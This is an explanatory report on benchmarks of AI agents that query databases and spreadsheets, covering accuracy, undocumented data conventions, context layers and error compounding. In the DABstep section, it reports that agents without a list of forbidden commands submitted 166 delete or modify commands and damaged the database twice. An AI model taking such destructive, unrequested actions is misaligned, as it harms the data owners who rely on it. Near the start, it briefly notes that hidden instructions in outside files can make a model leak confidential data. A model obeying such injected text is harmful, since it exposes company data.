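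Companies usually keep their largest tables in databases, which can group the rows and return only the totals, but the difficulty then is getting access. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI built an internal data agent that thousands of its employees use to query 70,000 datasets, and that Uber's version handles over 1.2 million queries a month. An analyst with an ordinary subscription and no connection to the company's database has to ask a colleague for an export, which is still subject to the upload limit.

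Administrators also have reasons to restrict these tools. A file from outside the company can contain hidden instructions that cause a model to send confidential data elsewhere. Anthropic therefore runs Claude's programs in a closed environment, and business customers can block its internet access or turn off code execution. In Claude for Excel, large companies can also block workbooks with certain confidentiality labels, so an agent may not be allowed to see the figures even if it could do the calculation.

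### Damaged data and open-ended questions

Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building data agents and based the Data Agent Benchmark on the problems they heard about. It has 104 questions about 17 datasets, and every question needs data from at least two databases. Real company data are confidential, so they added inconsistencies to public data instead. In a table of government contracts, one amount might read "1500000", another "1.5M", another "one million five hundred thousand dollars" and another "$1,050,000 + $450,000". They also gave the same book the code "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in the other.

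Three agents each attempted every question five times. The best, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, answered 57% correctly on average. The scoring was generous, since an answer passed if it contained the right result, even if it also contained wrong ones.

The agents usually found the right data. About 90% of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or a faulty program. The mistakes included averages of averages, numbers stored as text, codes that didn't match between tables, and date formats the program missed. To pull values out of text, the agents relied almost entirely on fixed search patterns, such as a dollar sign followed by digits, which work well only when every row has the same format.

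An earlier version of the test had 54 questions, and the best agent, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 38%. When given 50 attempts at each question, it answered only 69% of them correctly at least once. The two versions contain different questions, so the rise from 38% to 57% doesn't directly measure progress.

In *SLEUTHBENCH*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) tested a different weakness. They planted patterns in public tables of 1,000 rows and asked six models, each able to run Python, to find them. Some questions were about data quality, such as which label really means "missing". Others were about how one column affects another, such as which feature's effect rises to a peak and then falls, and where the peak is.

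| Model | Data quality | Effects of columns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% |
| All six models | 83.8% | 41.9% |

The main obstacle was deciding what to compute, rather than running the code. To find an effect, a model has to choose among many combinations of columns and statistical methods. When Jia and colleagues gave the models ready-made statistics on every column, accuracy on these questions rose from 41.9% to 68.0%.

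Wording also mattered a great deal. With Python alone, the models got 51.0% of the questions about effects right when the question used statistical terms, and 32.8% when it described the same problem in business language. The model has to choose the calculation itself when a manager asks "what is going on in the West?" instead of "which region grew faster?"

The 83.8% for data quality may overstate how well the model would do in everyday use. Many of those questions told the model that something was wrong with the data and asked where. An analyst who just asks for growth by region gives no such hint, so a model that could find the text "44" when asked might never look for it.

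### Questions from Excel forums

The original SpreadsheetBench is closer to ordinary office work. Each of its 912 forum questions comes with about three workbooks that have the same layout but different data. A solution must work on all of them, which catches formulas that happen to fit only one file. The best score on the full set is 70.48%, which Google reported for Gemini in Google Sheets.

Part of the missing 30% was due to flaws in the test. Shortcut, a company that makes a spreadsheet agent, reviewed the tasks with the original researchers and described the process in *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025). Over half the tasks needed changes, because the instructions were ambiguous, the expected answer was wrong or a program couldn't check the result. They edited 382 tasks and removed 216, and the researchers dropped another 296 as too easy, which left 400 tasks in SpreadsheetBench Verified.

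Older tests of writing SQL have similar problems. Ma and colleagues cite error rates in the questions and reference answers of two widely used sets: 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow. An agent can lose a point for a correct answer when the label is wrong, or gain one by repeating the labeller's mistake, so both high and low scores on these sets are weak evidence of how well it writes SQL.

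GPT for Work, which sells an Excel add-in, ranked second on the official leaderboard for the 400 verified tasks when it published *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. An agent called Tetra-Beta-2 led with 94.25%. Sigurðarson reported an official score of 91.25% for GRID's agent in July 2026.

A typical task is to look up a value that matches two other columns, to copy the rows that meet certain conditions to another sheet, or to round amounts to the nearest $5. The graders compare the resulting cells with an expected answer, and one wrong cell fails the task. They don't grade pivot tables, charts or formatting. GPT for Work's agent scored 91% on the 161 lookup and aggregation tasks, the most relevant category here.

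GPT for Work reviewed its 30 failures and judged 19 to be defensible readings of unclear instructions. One task, for example, asked for the deletion of "blank rows" without saying whether a row counts as blank when only column A is empty. The other 11 were plain errors, such as a formula missing the dollar sign that keeps a reference fixed when someone copies the formula down a column. The company was assessing its own product, and generously. The benchmark's researchers accepted only four of the 21 corrections it proposed.

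Many failures are also due to chance. Sigurðarson ran the same agent five times on the same 100 tasks, and 12 of them passed in some runs and failed in others, even with the model set to choose the most likely token every time. Only 14 of the 400 tasks failed in all seven full runs with Claude Sonnet 5. A gap of a point or two between products on this leaderboard is therefore very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

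### A pivot table and one more step on a clean file

None of these tests directly measures how well models answer a manager's questions about a clean sales file with clearly explained columns, so any estimate has to come from similar tests. The agents on SpreadsheetBench Verified got over 90% of tasks right on strangers' workbooks, with instructions that were sometimes unclear. A query that needs a pivot table and one more step on a clean file is easier than many of those tasks, because the manager specifies the calculation and the columns contain what their names suggest. The agents also used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A current model that runs code probably gets between 95% and 99% of such queries right, whether the file has a thousand rows or a million, as long as it fits within the product's limits.

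At 97% accuracy, someone who asks 20 such questions a week would still get two or three wrong answers a month, and those would look like the right ones. Asking for the same figure again in a new chat should catch some of them, because many failures don't recur. It won't help if the question is ambiguous and the model picks the wrong reading both times. The estimate also depends heavily on the file being clean and documented. In tests by Ma and colleagues on deliberately damaged databases, the best agent was wrong 43% of the time.

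## Knowing what the data mean: unwritten rules and dirty records

A program can read every row, do the arithmetic correctly and still return the wrong number when a code, a blank or a link between two tables follows a convention that isn't written in the file. Suppose the sales file from the earlier examples has an extra column called Type, and West's last row, the 44, has a 9 there. Everyone in the finance department knows that a 9 marks goods shipped to another of the company's regions, and that these shipments don't count as sales. West's sales for 2025 are then 60, not 104, so East grew faster.

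The right answer is now 60, although 60 was wrong in the earlier example, where a formula produced it by skipping a number stored as text. Checking row counts or grand totals would not lead an agent to the right answer.

### A blank that means "all"

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes et al., 2025) tests agents on this problem with 450 questions taken from the work of analysts at Adyen, a payments company. An agent gets 138,236 card payments, a table of fee rules, some reference data and a manual that explains the business terms, and it can run Python. The 72 easy questions mostly need one table. The 378 hard ones require combining several tables with rules from the manual, for example to work out how a merchant's fees would change if it moved to another business category.

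Each fee rule lists the payments it covers, a fixed amount and a rate. The fee is the fixed amount plus the payment's value times the rate divided by 10,000, according to *Context belongs in the warehouse* by MotherDuck, a database company that has written at length about DABstep. If several rules match a payment, their fees add up, as MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* explains. A blank in a rule means "applies to all", not "unknown".

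Here is a small invented fee table:

| Rule | Card type | Fixed amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | credit | €0.10 | 20 |
| B | debit | €0.05 | 15 |
| C | (blank) | €0.05 | 10 |

And here are the fees on three payments:

| Payment | Fee from rule A or B | Fee from rule C | Correct fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, €100 | €0.30 | €0.15 | €0.45 |
| Credit, €200 | €0.50 | €0.25 | €0.75 |
| Debit, €100 | €0.20 | €0.15 | €0.35 |
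| Total | €1.00 | €0.55 | €1.55 |

The obvious query looks for rules whose card type equals the payment's card type. In SQL a blank doesn't equal anything, so the query drops rule C and returns €1.00, which is more than a third too low. The second line of this condition fixes it:

```
WHERE rule.card_type = payment.card_type
   OR rule.card_type IS NULL
```

With the fix, each payment appears twice after the join, once for each matching rule. The same kind of duplication wrongly doubled West's sales when West had two managers. Here it is correct, and an agent that removed the duplicates would get the fees wrong.

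The error can also be too small to notice. In one DABstep question, agents must find the average fee that the card scheme NexPay would charge on a €50 credit payment. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, traced how different agents answered it. The right answer is 0.352294, but agents that dropped the rules with blanks answered 0.353053, which is about 0.2% too high.

The manual explains what a blank means, but not that the fee table's list columns use an empty list, rather than a blank, to mean "all". An agent can work this out by studying the table. If it gets this wrong, it will probably get most of the hardest questions wrong. Ye found that reversing the convention changed the answers to 87 of the 97 questions that require matching actual payments to fee rules.

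### Progress on the hard questions

Egg and colleagues tested 16 models in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the hard questions, answering 14.55% correctly, compared with 76.39% of the easy ones. Agents could usually apply a formula that the manual stated outright, but they failed much more often when a rule was only implied or when they had to combine several rules. They also often started calculating before they had read the relevant definitions.

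By 2026 the scores on hard questions were several times higher. Jia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DataPraxis*, report these results:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.67% | 41.01% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.72% | 44.71% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.33% | 45.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.50% | 48.68% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.50% | 49.47% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.28% | 53.70% |
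| Kimi-K3 | 84.72% | 69.58% |

They ran the models in Claude Code, except for Claude Opus 5, whose score they copied from the public leaderboard. That score may come from a different harness, so the 21-point lead that Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has over Claude Opus 5 is weak evidence that Kimi-K3 is better at this work. The table leaves out GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

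Training on similar work helps a lot. Jia, Shi and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 5,000 worked examples of data analysis from 15 fields, including business, finance and sports. Its score on the hard questions rose from 26.46% to 49.74%, about the same as Claude Opus 5's.

### The same tools with and without the written meanings

Many companies now give their agents a context layer, which is documentation the agent can consult to find out what columns, codes and measures mean. Vendors report large gains from context layers, but their comparisons usually change several things at once, because the agent also gets new lookup tools and often ready-made calculations.

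Ye separated these. Working from the DABstep manual, Ye wrote a file that describes the columns of five tables and defines 14 measures, each with a piece of SQL that the agent can reuse. Four models then answered the same questions under four conditions:

1. Bare tables: the agent can list the tables, look at their columns and run SQL, but it has no documentation.
2. Empty lookup tools: the agent has nine tools and an instruction to look up meanings before it writes SQL. Ye deleted all the explanations, so each lookup returns a message that no documentation is available.
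3. Manual in the prompt: the agent has the same tools as with bare tables, and its instructions contain the whole DABstep manual.
4. Full lookup tools: the agent has the nine tools and the explanations.

These are the shares of hard questions that each model got right:

| Model | Bare tables | Empty lookup tools | Manual in the prompt | Full lookup tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 55.1% |
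| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 77.4% |

Accuracy was 34 to 46 points higher when models had lookup tools with written explanations than when they had only the tables. Most of the gain came from the explanations, which raised accuracy by 26 to 36 points when added to the same tools. Without the explanations, the tools added 14 to 15 points for the two stronger models and little or nothing for the two cheaper ones.

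DABstep's answers are secret, so Ye reconstructed most of them from leaderboard submissions that the official grader had marked correct. This made the scores a few points too high. To check the main result, Ye submitted two sets of GLM's answers to the leaderboard. On the hard questions, GLM scored 51.9% with the full lookup tools and 18.8% with the manual in the prompt, so the gap is real, at least for GLM. Individual answers are much less stable than overall accuracy. When Ye ran almost the same test on GLM again, the overall accuracy was similar, but 94 of 401 answers switched between right and wrong.

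The benefit was also limited to questions on the topic the file described. Ye's file covers fees, the subject of 294 of the 332 hard questions in the test. On the other 38, it had no detectable advantage over the manual in the prompt. On the easy questions, the pasted manual did better than the lookup tools with all four models.

Ye's file also listed commands that the agent must not use, such as those that delete or change tables. Agents with this list submitted none of these commands, while agents without it submitted 166 and damaged the database twice.

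### Why looking up a rule beat pasting the manual

Pasting the manual into the prompt barely helped Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 22.9% without it and 23.8% with it. The whole prompt is only about 6,000 tokens, a tiny part of a current context window, so lack of space can't be the reason.

In the NexPay question, both agents had the rule about blanks. The agent with the pasted manual did not apply it. The agent with the lookup tools requested the entry on fees, noted that a rule covers credit payments if its credit column is "true or null", and got the right answer. Ye argues that the lookup helps because it puts the rule in front of the model just before the model writes the query, while the pasted rule sits in the middle of a long prompt, where models are more likely to overlook it.

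Ye also searched the agents' SQL for six conventions, using the 97 questions that require all six. With the lookup tools, the four models used all six in 39%, 65%, 55% and 98% of cases. With the pasted manual, no model used all six in more than 9% of cases.

This comparison somewhat favors the lookup tools. One of the six conventions is that an empty list means "all", which the manual omits, so an agent with only the manual had to discover it. The lookup tools also returned SQL that the model could copy, while the manual explains the rules in prose. Ye did not test a version without these advantages, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the timing of the lookup. For a firm choosing between the two, short entries with working SQL that the agent fetches one at a time are still better than a manual pasted in whole.

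Agents with the full lookup tools also needed the fewest steps on all four models and cost the least per correct answer on three. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, where they cost 6.7 cents per correct answer, compared with 6.2 cents with the pasted manual, because the manual repeats from one prompt to the next and providers charge less for repeated text.

### Near-perfect scores from prepared answers

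Some systems do far better on DABstep than any of these agents. MotherDuck reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap model, answered 418 of 419 questions correctly using MotherDuck's Guides, which contain explanations and worked SQL templates. In *Towards a Context Layer for Self-Improving Data Agents*, Döhmen, Matson and Tigani of MotherDuck report that accuracy on hard questions rose from 29.8% to 93.2% after they added documentation and views. A view is a saved query that works like a table. If a data team writes a view that already applies the fee rules, the agent only has to pick the right merchant and month.

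Ye reports that the best validated system on the public leaderboard scored 89.95% on hard questions and the runner-up scored 87.57%. Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard* had stopped accepting new systems for validation by late August 2026 because a second version of the test was due within weeks.

These scores may not carry over to new questions, because DABstep's questions are so alike. Its 378 hard questions are variations on just 23, with a different merchant, month or amount, so a question the developers haven't seen is usually a close copy of one they have. The developers of the top system also checked their ready-made functions against the benchmark's answers, and the MotherDuck employee who wrote about semantic layers aimed to get every known question right, not to do well on unseen ones. That goal makes sense for a company whose managers want the same report every month, but it doesn't help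 much with new questions.

Ye measured the difference by turning the SQL in the documentation into two views. The views gave the right answer to all 176 hard questions that they covered, which is 53% of the total, and no answer to the rest. Models that had to write their own queries from the documentation did worse on those 176 questions but could also attempt the others:

| Model, with full lookup tools | 176 questions the views cover | 148 questions that need further reasoning |
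|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.8% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 62.7% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.9% | 56.1% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the views would add only five points on the questions they cover. Somebody has to write and maintain a view for each measure, so views are most useful for figures that people request often or that the model keeps getting wrong.

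Documentation helped less in a smaller test outside DABstep. MotherDuck's *Trust the agents you build on your data* (2026) used 40 questions about an invented company with 82 tables. A 450-line guide to the company's business terms raised accuracy from 50% to 73%. MotherDuck has an interest in the result, but a firm documenting its data for the first time can probably expect accuracy closer to 73% than to 99.8%.

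### Errors the model knows about

DABstep's data are clean, and its difficulty comes from the rules. Real tables also contain missing values, impossible numbers and contradictory entries, which a model has to find and then decide how to handle.

Deciding how to handle errors is a large part of the problem. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 154 pairs of a table and a question. Human reviewers identified every error that could affect the answer and worked out how to handle it. Suppose a row shows five units at €20 each and a total of –1. The reviewers can use the other two values to correct the total to €100. If the number of units is missing too, nobody can recover the total, and the reviewers would leave the row out.

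Each model answered the questions from three versions of each table. One was the original, one had the errors marked, and in one the reviewers had already made the repairs. With the marked tables, the models also received an instruction to correct a marked value if the table supported a correction and otherwise to leave out the row. These are the results for models that could run code:

| Model | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
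|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

On the repaired tables, all three models were nearly as accurate as expected on a clean file. On the marked tables, they were 39 to 59 points less accurate, even though every relevant error was marked. Accuracy was only 8 to 11 points higher with the errors marked than with them unmarked, and the sample is too small to be sure that marking them helped at all.

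None of these was a leading model in late 2026, so the gap is probably smaller for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The test also accepts only one answer to each question, while an analyst might have good reasons to estimate a missing value instead of dropping the row. But in most cases one repair was better than the others, because the reviewers changed a value only when the table supported the correction.

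Finding the errors is hard too. Models that read the table without code were more likely to find all the relevant errors when these were close together or near the end. Zhang and colleagues therefore had models inspect each table five times, with the rows in a different order each time, and then gave a code-running agent the combined list of suspected errors and detailed advice on repairs. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models, but the best still reached only 67.7%. With Qwen Plus, the five inspections together found every relevant error in 111 tables, but the agent still gave wrong answers for 39 of them. The method also produces false alarms. Qwen Plus flagged rows in 10 of 13 tables in which no error affected the answer.

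### Enron's workbooks

Real office files combine undocumented rules with messy data. *FINCH* (2025) is a test based mainly on the records of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, which include about 15,000 spreadsheets and 500,000 emails. Some tasks come from emails in which one employee asks another to change an attached workbook, some from successive versions of a workbook that show what changed, and some from finished reports by other organisations. A language model drafted many of the task descriptions, and five experts spent over 700 hours correcting and completing them.

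The result is 172 assignments, such as updating a budget, correcting a ranking or extending a valuation. Half of them involve at least 15,000 cells. Human graders passed an assignment only if the agent followed the instructions without serious errors or unwanted changes.

GPT-5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of the assignments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25.0%. GPT-5.1 Pro passed almost half of the single-task assignments but only one of the 18 with four or more tasks. An automated grader judged 69.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's results complete but only 45.3% correct.

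The researchers went through Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures and classified each by its first clear error:

| First error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misread the logic of existing formulas or wrote wrong new ones | 35% |
| Took data from the wrong sheet, table, row or column | 25% |
| Wrote code that didn't run or didn't fit the sheet's layout | 25% |
| Misunderstood the task | 10% |
| Got the formatting, a chart or the final report wrong | 5% |

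One pricing sheet has a column headed "IF NGPL MidContinent index (@ Baker)". Its formula shows that the column reflects a 55-day payment period, although the heading suggests a daily measure of exposure to gas prices. A model that reads only the heading and the values will misinterpret the column and get the later steps wrong. The formula is the column's only documentation, and it is lost when someone pastes the sheet into a chat window as comma-separated text. An agent that works on the file itself can still read the formula, but only if it checks the cells for one.

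These models date from late 2025, and current ones would very likely pass more of the assignments. Progress on DABstep's hard questions suggests the improvement could be large.

### Whether the model or the firm has to change

The models were clearly part of the limit. The best general-purpose agent's score on DABstep's hard questions rose from 14.55% to 69.58% in little more than a year, with the same manual and fee table. Some of that rise could reflect leaked answers, because the leaderboard publishes graded submissions that a new model might have seen in training. Leakage is unlikely to explain most of the rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol still got only 37% right from bare tables.

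But better documentation also produced large gains without any change to the model. On the 176 questions that the documentation fully settles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.8% with bare tables and 94.9% with the full lookup tools. Across all the hard questions, it still got 75 wrong with those tools, and 65 of these needed further reasoning, such as working out what a merchant would pay under different rules. More documentation may not help much with those 65. However, 26 of them come from one group of 30 nearly identical questions, so a single misunderstanding could account for a large share of the errors.

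A better model can work out some conventions for itself. It could learn what an empty list means by examining the fee table, or what a column means by reading its formula. But it can't tell from a 9 in the Type column that the finance department leaves those rows out of sales. Somebody at the company has to explain that, unless an old report or query shows it.

Sometimes the company has no single definition of a term. Anthropic (2026) warns that the simplified tables firms build for less technical staff often lead to overlapping views with inconsistent definitions as the business grows. If sales and finance count customers differently, a model can point out the conflict, but a manager has to decide which definition applies.

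Writing all this down takes a moderate amount of work. Ye's file has about 60,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 words, for five tables, and Ye had a manual to start from. A language model could draft much of a file like this from existing formulas, queries and reports, and employees could then correct it. Agents could also ask questions when they are unsure. DABstep grades only the final answer, so agents get no credit for a good question, but Egg and colleagues want future versions to test whether agents can ask for clarification.

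Securities analysts have a harder job here than a company's own staff. They can document the conventions in their own workbooks, but they don't control how the companies they follow define their figures. If a filing doesn't explain what a company includes in "adjusted profit", analysts have to ask the company, even if they use an agent for the work.

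## How one wrong number spreads through a long calculation

When an agent misreads a definition or takes a figure from the wrong column, the error carries into later formulas that use the result. Suppose an agent values the chain of shops with a small DCF (discounted cash flow) model, which converts forecast cash into today's money and adds it up. If the cash grows at a steady rate forever, the sum equals next year's cash divided by the difference between the discount rate (the yearly return investors demand) and the growth rate. The agent should use 3% growth but copies 4% from a more optimistic scenario.

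| Cell | Where it comes from | Correct | With the wrong growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash next year | input | $50m | $50m |
| Discount rate | input | 8% | 8% |
| Growth rate | input | 3% | 4% |
| Debt | input | $600m | $600m |
| Number of shares | input | 100m | 100m |
| Value of the business | cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate) | $1,000m | $1,250m |
| Value of all shares | value of the business − debt | $400m | $650m |
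| Value of one share | value of all shares ÷ number of shares | $4.00 | $6.50 |

All three formulas are correct, but the wrong number makes the business look 25% more valuable than it should. Since the debt stays the same, the whole increase goes to the shareholders, so each share looks 63% more valuable than it should. A mistake in the number of shares would have affected only the last line.

### The chance of getting every step right

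If a calculation has n linked steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that every step is right is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent gets all of 50 steps right 61% of the time and all of 100 steps right 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time over 100 steps, it needs about 99.9% accuracy per step. The same compounding of errors made exact totals over long tables hard for models without tools.

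*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps an agent can manage as ln(s)/ln(p), where s is the target success rate and p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% success rate, 99% accuracy per step is enough for 69 steps and 99.9% is enough for 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which might go unnoticed in a test of short tasks, makes the manageable chain ten times as long.

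Agents also check their work. In Vals AI's financial-modelling test, they write most of the workbook early, then make smaller edits and checks. If an agent makes a mistake in a share e of its steps and fixes a share d of those mistakes, the remaining error rate is e(1 − d). For example, if it makes mistakes in 1% of steps and fixes 80% of them, 0.2% of steps remain wrong, and the chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to 82%.

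| Linked steps | 1% errors, none caught | 1% errors, 80% caught | 1% errors, 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 90% |
| 500 | under 1% | 37% | 61% |

A step here means a decision, such as which figure to use or how to calculate tax. An agent that writes one formula and copies it across 40 quarters has made one decision, and Excel does the arithmetic. A workbook with thousands of formulas may therefore depend on only a few dozen decisions.

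### Why real errors don't follow the formula

Mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose half of all workbooks are clear and the agent makes no mistakes in them, while the other half are confusing and it gets 2% of steps wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent completes 57% of 100-step chains correctly, compared with 37% if every workbook were equally hard.

Some mistakes matter little. If the agent enters the shop chain's debt as $610m instead of $600m, it values the share at $3.90 instead of $4.00, which may not change the recommendation. Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the agent overstates sales and costs by the same amount, it still gets the right profit. But one early misreading, such as using the wrong year's accounts, can make every later result wrong.

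The accuracy of each step can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in over half its runs by the 15th turn. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, 86% of the runs would still have been free of mistakes at that point.

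This happened partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness. Reasoning mode removed it in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

With reasoning on, models could also do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step was equally hard, that means GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right. These models are from 2025, so current ones probably do better. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on this exercise is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, because the exercise gives the model the plan and all the information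 it needs.

Even with reasoning on, a model can be less likely to get the same steps right when the task is longer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the shorter version and 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the longer one.

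By the pⁿ formula, a model that gets all 24 steps right in 87% of runs should get all 48 right in 76%. Zhao's figures imply that fewer than a quarter of the runs did. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task. For both models, the largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Neither model had tools, and an agent that leaves arithmetic to Excel would avoid most of these mistakes. But accuracy on short tasks may still overstate accuracy on long ones, because a long assignment gives an agent more instructions and figures to keep track of.

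### Half-lives and rising tides

Researchers disagree about how quickly success rates fall as realistic tasks get longer. Much of the argument is about data from METR, which tests AI agents. METR timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and computer research, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that these data fit a simple rule in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so by this rule it should have succeeded 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks and 99% of the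 time only on tasks of less than a minute. METR's own estimate for 80% success was 15 minutes.

Other agents were further from the rule. Under Ord's rule of a constant failure rate, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the data, reports a ratio between a quarter and a sixth. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than the rule would predict from their results on long ones.

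Ord changed position in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts that the failure rate probably falls as a task proceeds, even more for people than for AI agents. The more flexible curve also makes very high reliability harder to estimate. Two curves fit the data about equally well, but one gives a task length for 99% success that is a twentieth of the other's. Anyone who needs 99% reliability can learn very little from these data about how long a task they can delegate.

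Zhao objects that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't show how the risk changes within one task. In the example with clear and confusing workbooks, the average failure rate starts at 1% per step. After 100 steps, it is only 0.23% among the chains that are still correct, because most of them belong to clear workbooks. No single workbook has become safer. An analyst therefore can't conclude from METR's data that an agent needs less checking once it has a good start.

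The decline is much gentler on a different set of tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 17,000 ratings of answers by 41 language models to tasks from a wide range of jobs. The raters had worked in the job each task came from. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits as at least minimally sufficient.

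Mertens and colleagues found that 60% of answers succeeded on average, falling to about 52% when tasks were ten times as long. By the third quarter of 2025, the estimated success rate of the leading models was 79% on five-minute tasks and 60% on 24-hour tasks. If the five-minute rate applied independently to each of the 288 five-minute periods in 24 hours, the chance of success would be practically zero. In business and financial jobs, 57% of answers succeeded, and the rate did not clearly decline with task length. Mertens and colleagues call the overall pattern a rising tide because newer models improve on short and long tasks together. If progress continues at the same pace, they expect success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029.

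The two sets of results can both be right, because their tasks have different structures. In software, one bug can make a whole program fail. One of the week-long tasks in the rising-tide study was to design a leadership programme, and a weak section on mentoring doesn't make the programme's budget wrong. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the decline is steeper when more steps depend on one another.

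The test also left out most of what makes a financial model difficult. All the information had to fit into a prompt of about 150 words, answers were limited to 700 words, and the models didn't work with files. The results are therefore better evidence about an analyst's commentary and planning than about a linked workbook. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person, and errors in those estimates would make the decline look gentler than it is.

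### Vals AI's test of financial models

Vals AI's Excel Modeling Benchmark tests agents on linked workbooks. Financial experts wrote its 103 tasks, which are the five-hour assignments mentioned earlier, and built a correct workbook for each. The published scores come from 51 tasks that Vals AI keeps private. In a typical task, the agent receives past accounts or customer data and must build a complete model that still works when somebody changes an input or switches scenarios.

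Each agent does every task in two ways. In template mode, it receives the correct workbook's layout without numbers or formulas and fills it in. Its score is the share of graded cells whose values match the correct ones. In scratch mode, it starts with no workbook, and another language model checks the result against a list of requirements for numbers, formulas and presentation. The overall score is the average of the two modes' scores.

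These are some of the results for version 1 of the test, as of 20 October 2026:

| Model | Overall | Template | Scratch | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.67% | 80.8% | 72.6% | $15.93 | 30 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.94% | 81.4% | 70.5% | $9.33 | 35 min |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.71% | 80.9% | 70.5% | $6.53 | 37 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.24% | 79.6% | 70.8% | $11.80 | 38 min |
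| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.34% | 75.3% | 69.1% | $6.01 | 10 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.70% | 74.8% | 69.1% | $5.83 | 13 min |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.52% | 70.4% | 66.4% | $0.14 | 17 min |

The top four models are within 1.5 points of each other, which is too close to rank them reliably on 51 tasks. Costs differ much more. GPT-6 Luna scored eight points lower than Claude Fable 5.1 but cost less than a hundredth as much. Progress during 2026 was fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored only 52.62%.

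Vals AI has since replaced version 1 with version 1.1, which uses a newer model as the judge. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 76.46% on Vals AI's Earnings Modeling Bench v1.1, which is probably the same test under another name. The change of judge makes that score hard to compare with the ones above. The version 1 results don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Scores also differ by type of workbook:

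| Type of workbook | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a data room (the files a seller shows to buyers) | 87 | 85 | 79 |
| Comparison with similar companies | 82 | 83 | 78 |
| Merger or acquisition | 81 | 81 | 83 |
| Operating model (sales, costs and balance sheet) | 75 | 69 | 75 |
| Other | 72 | 74 | 60 |
| DCF | 70 | 66 | 64 |
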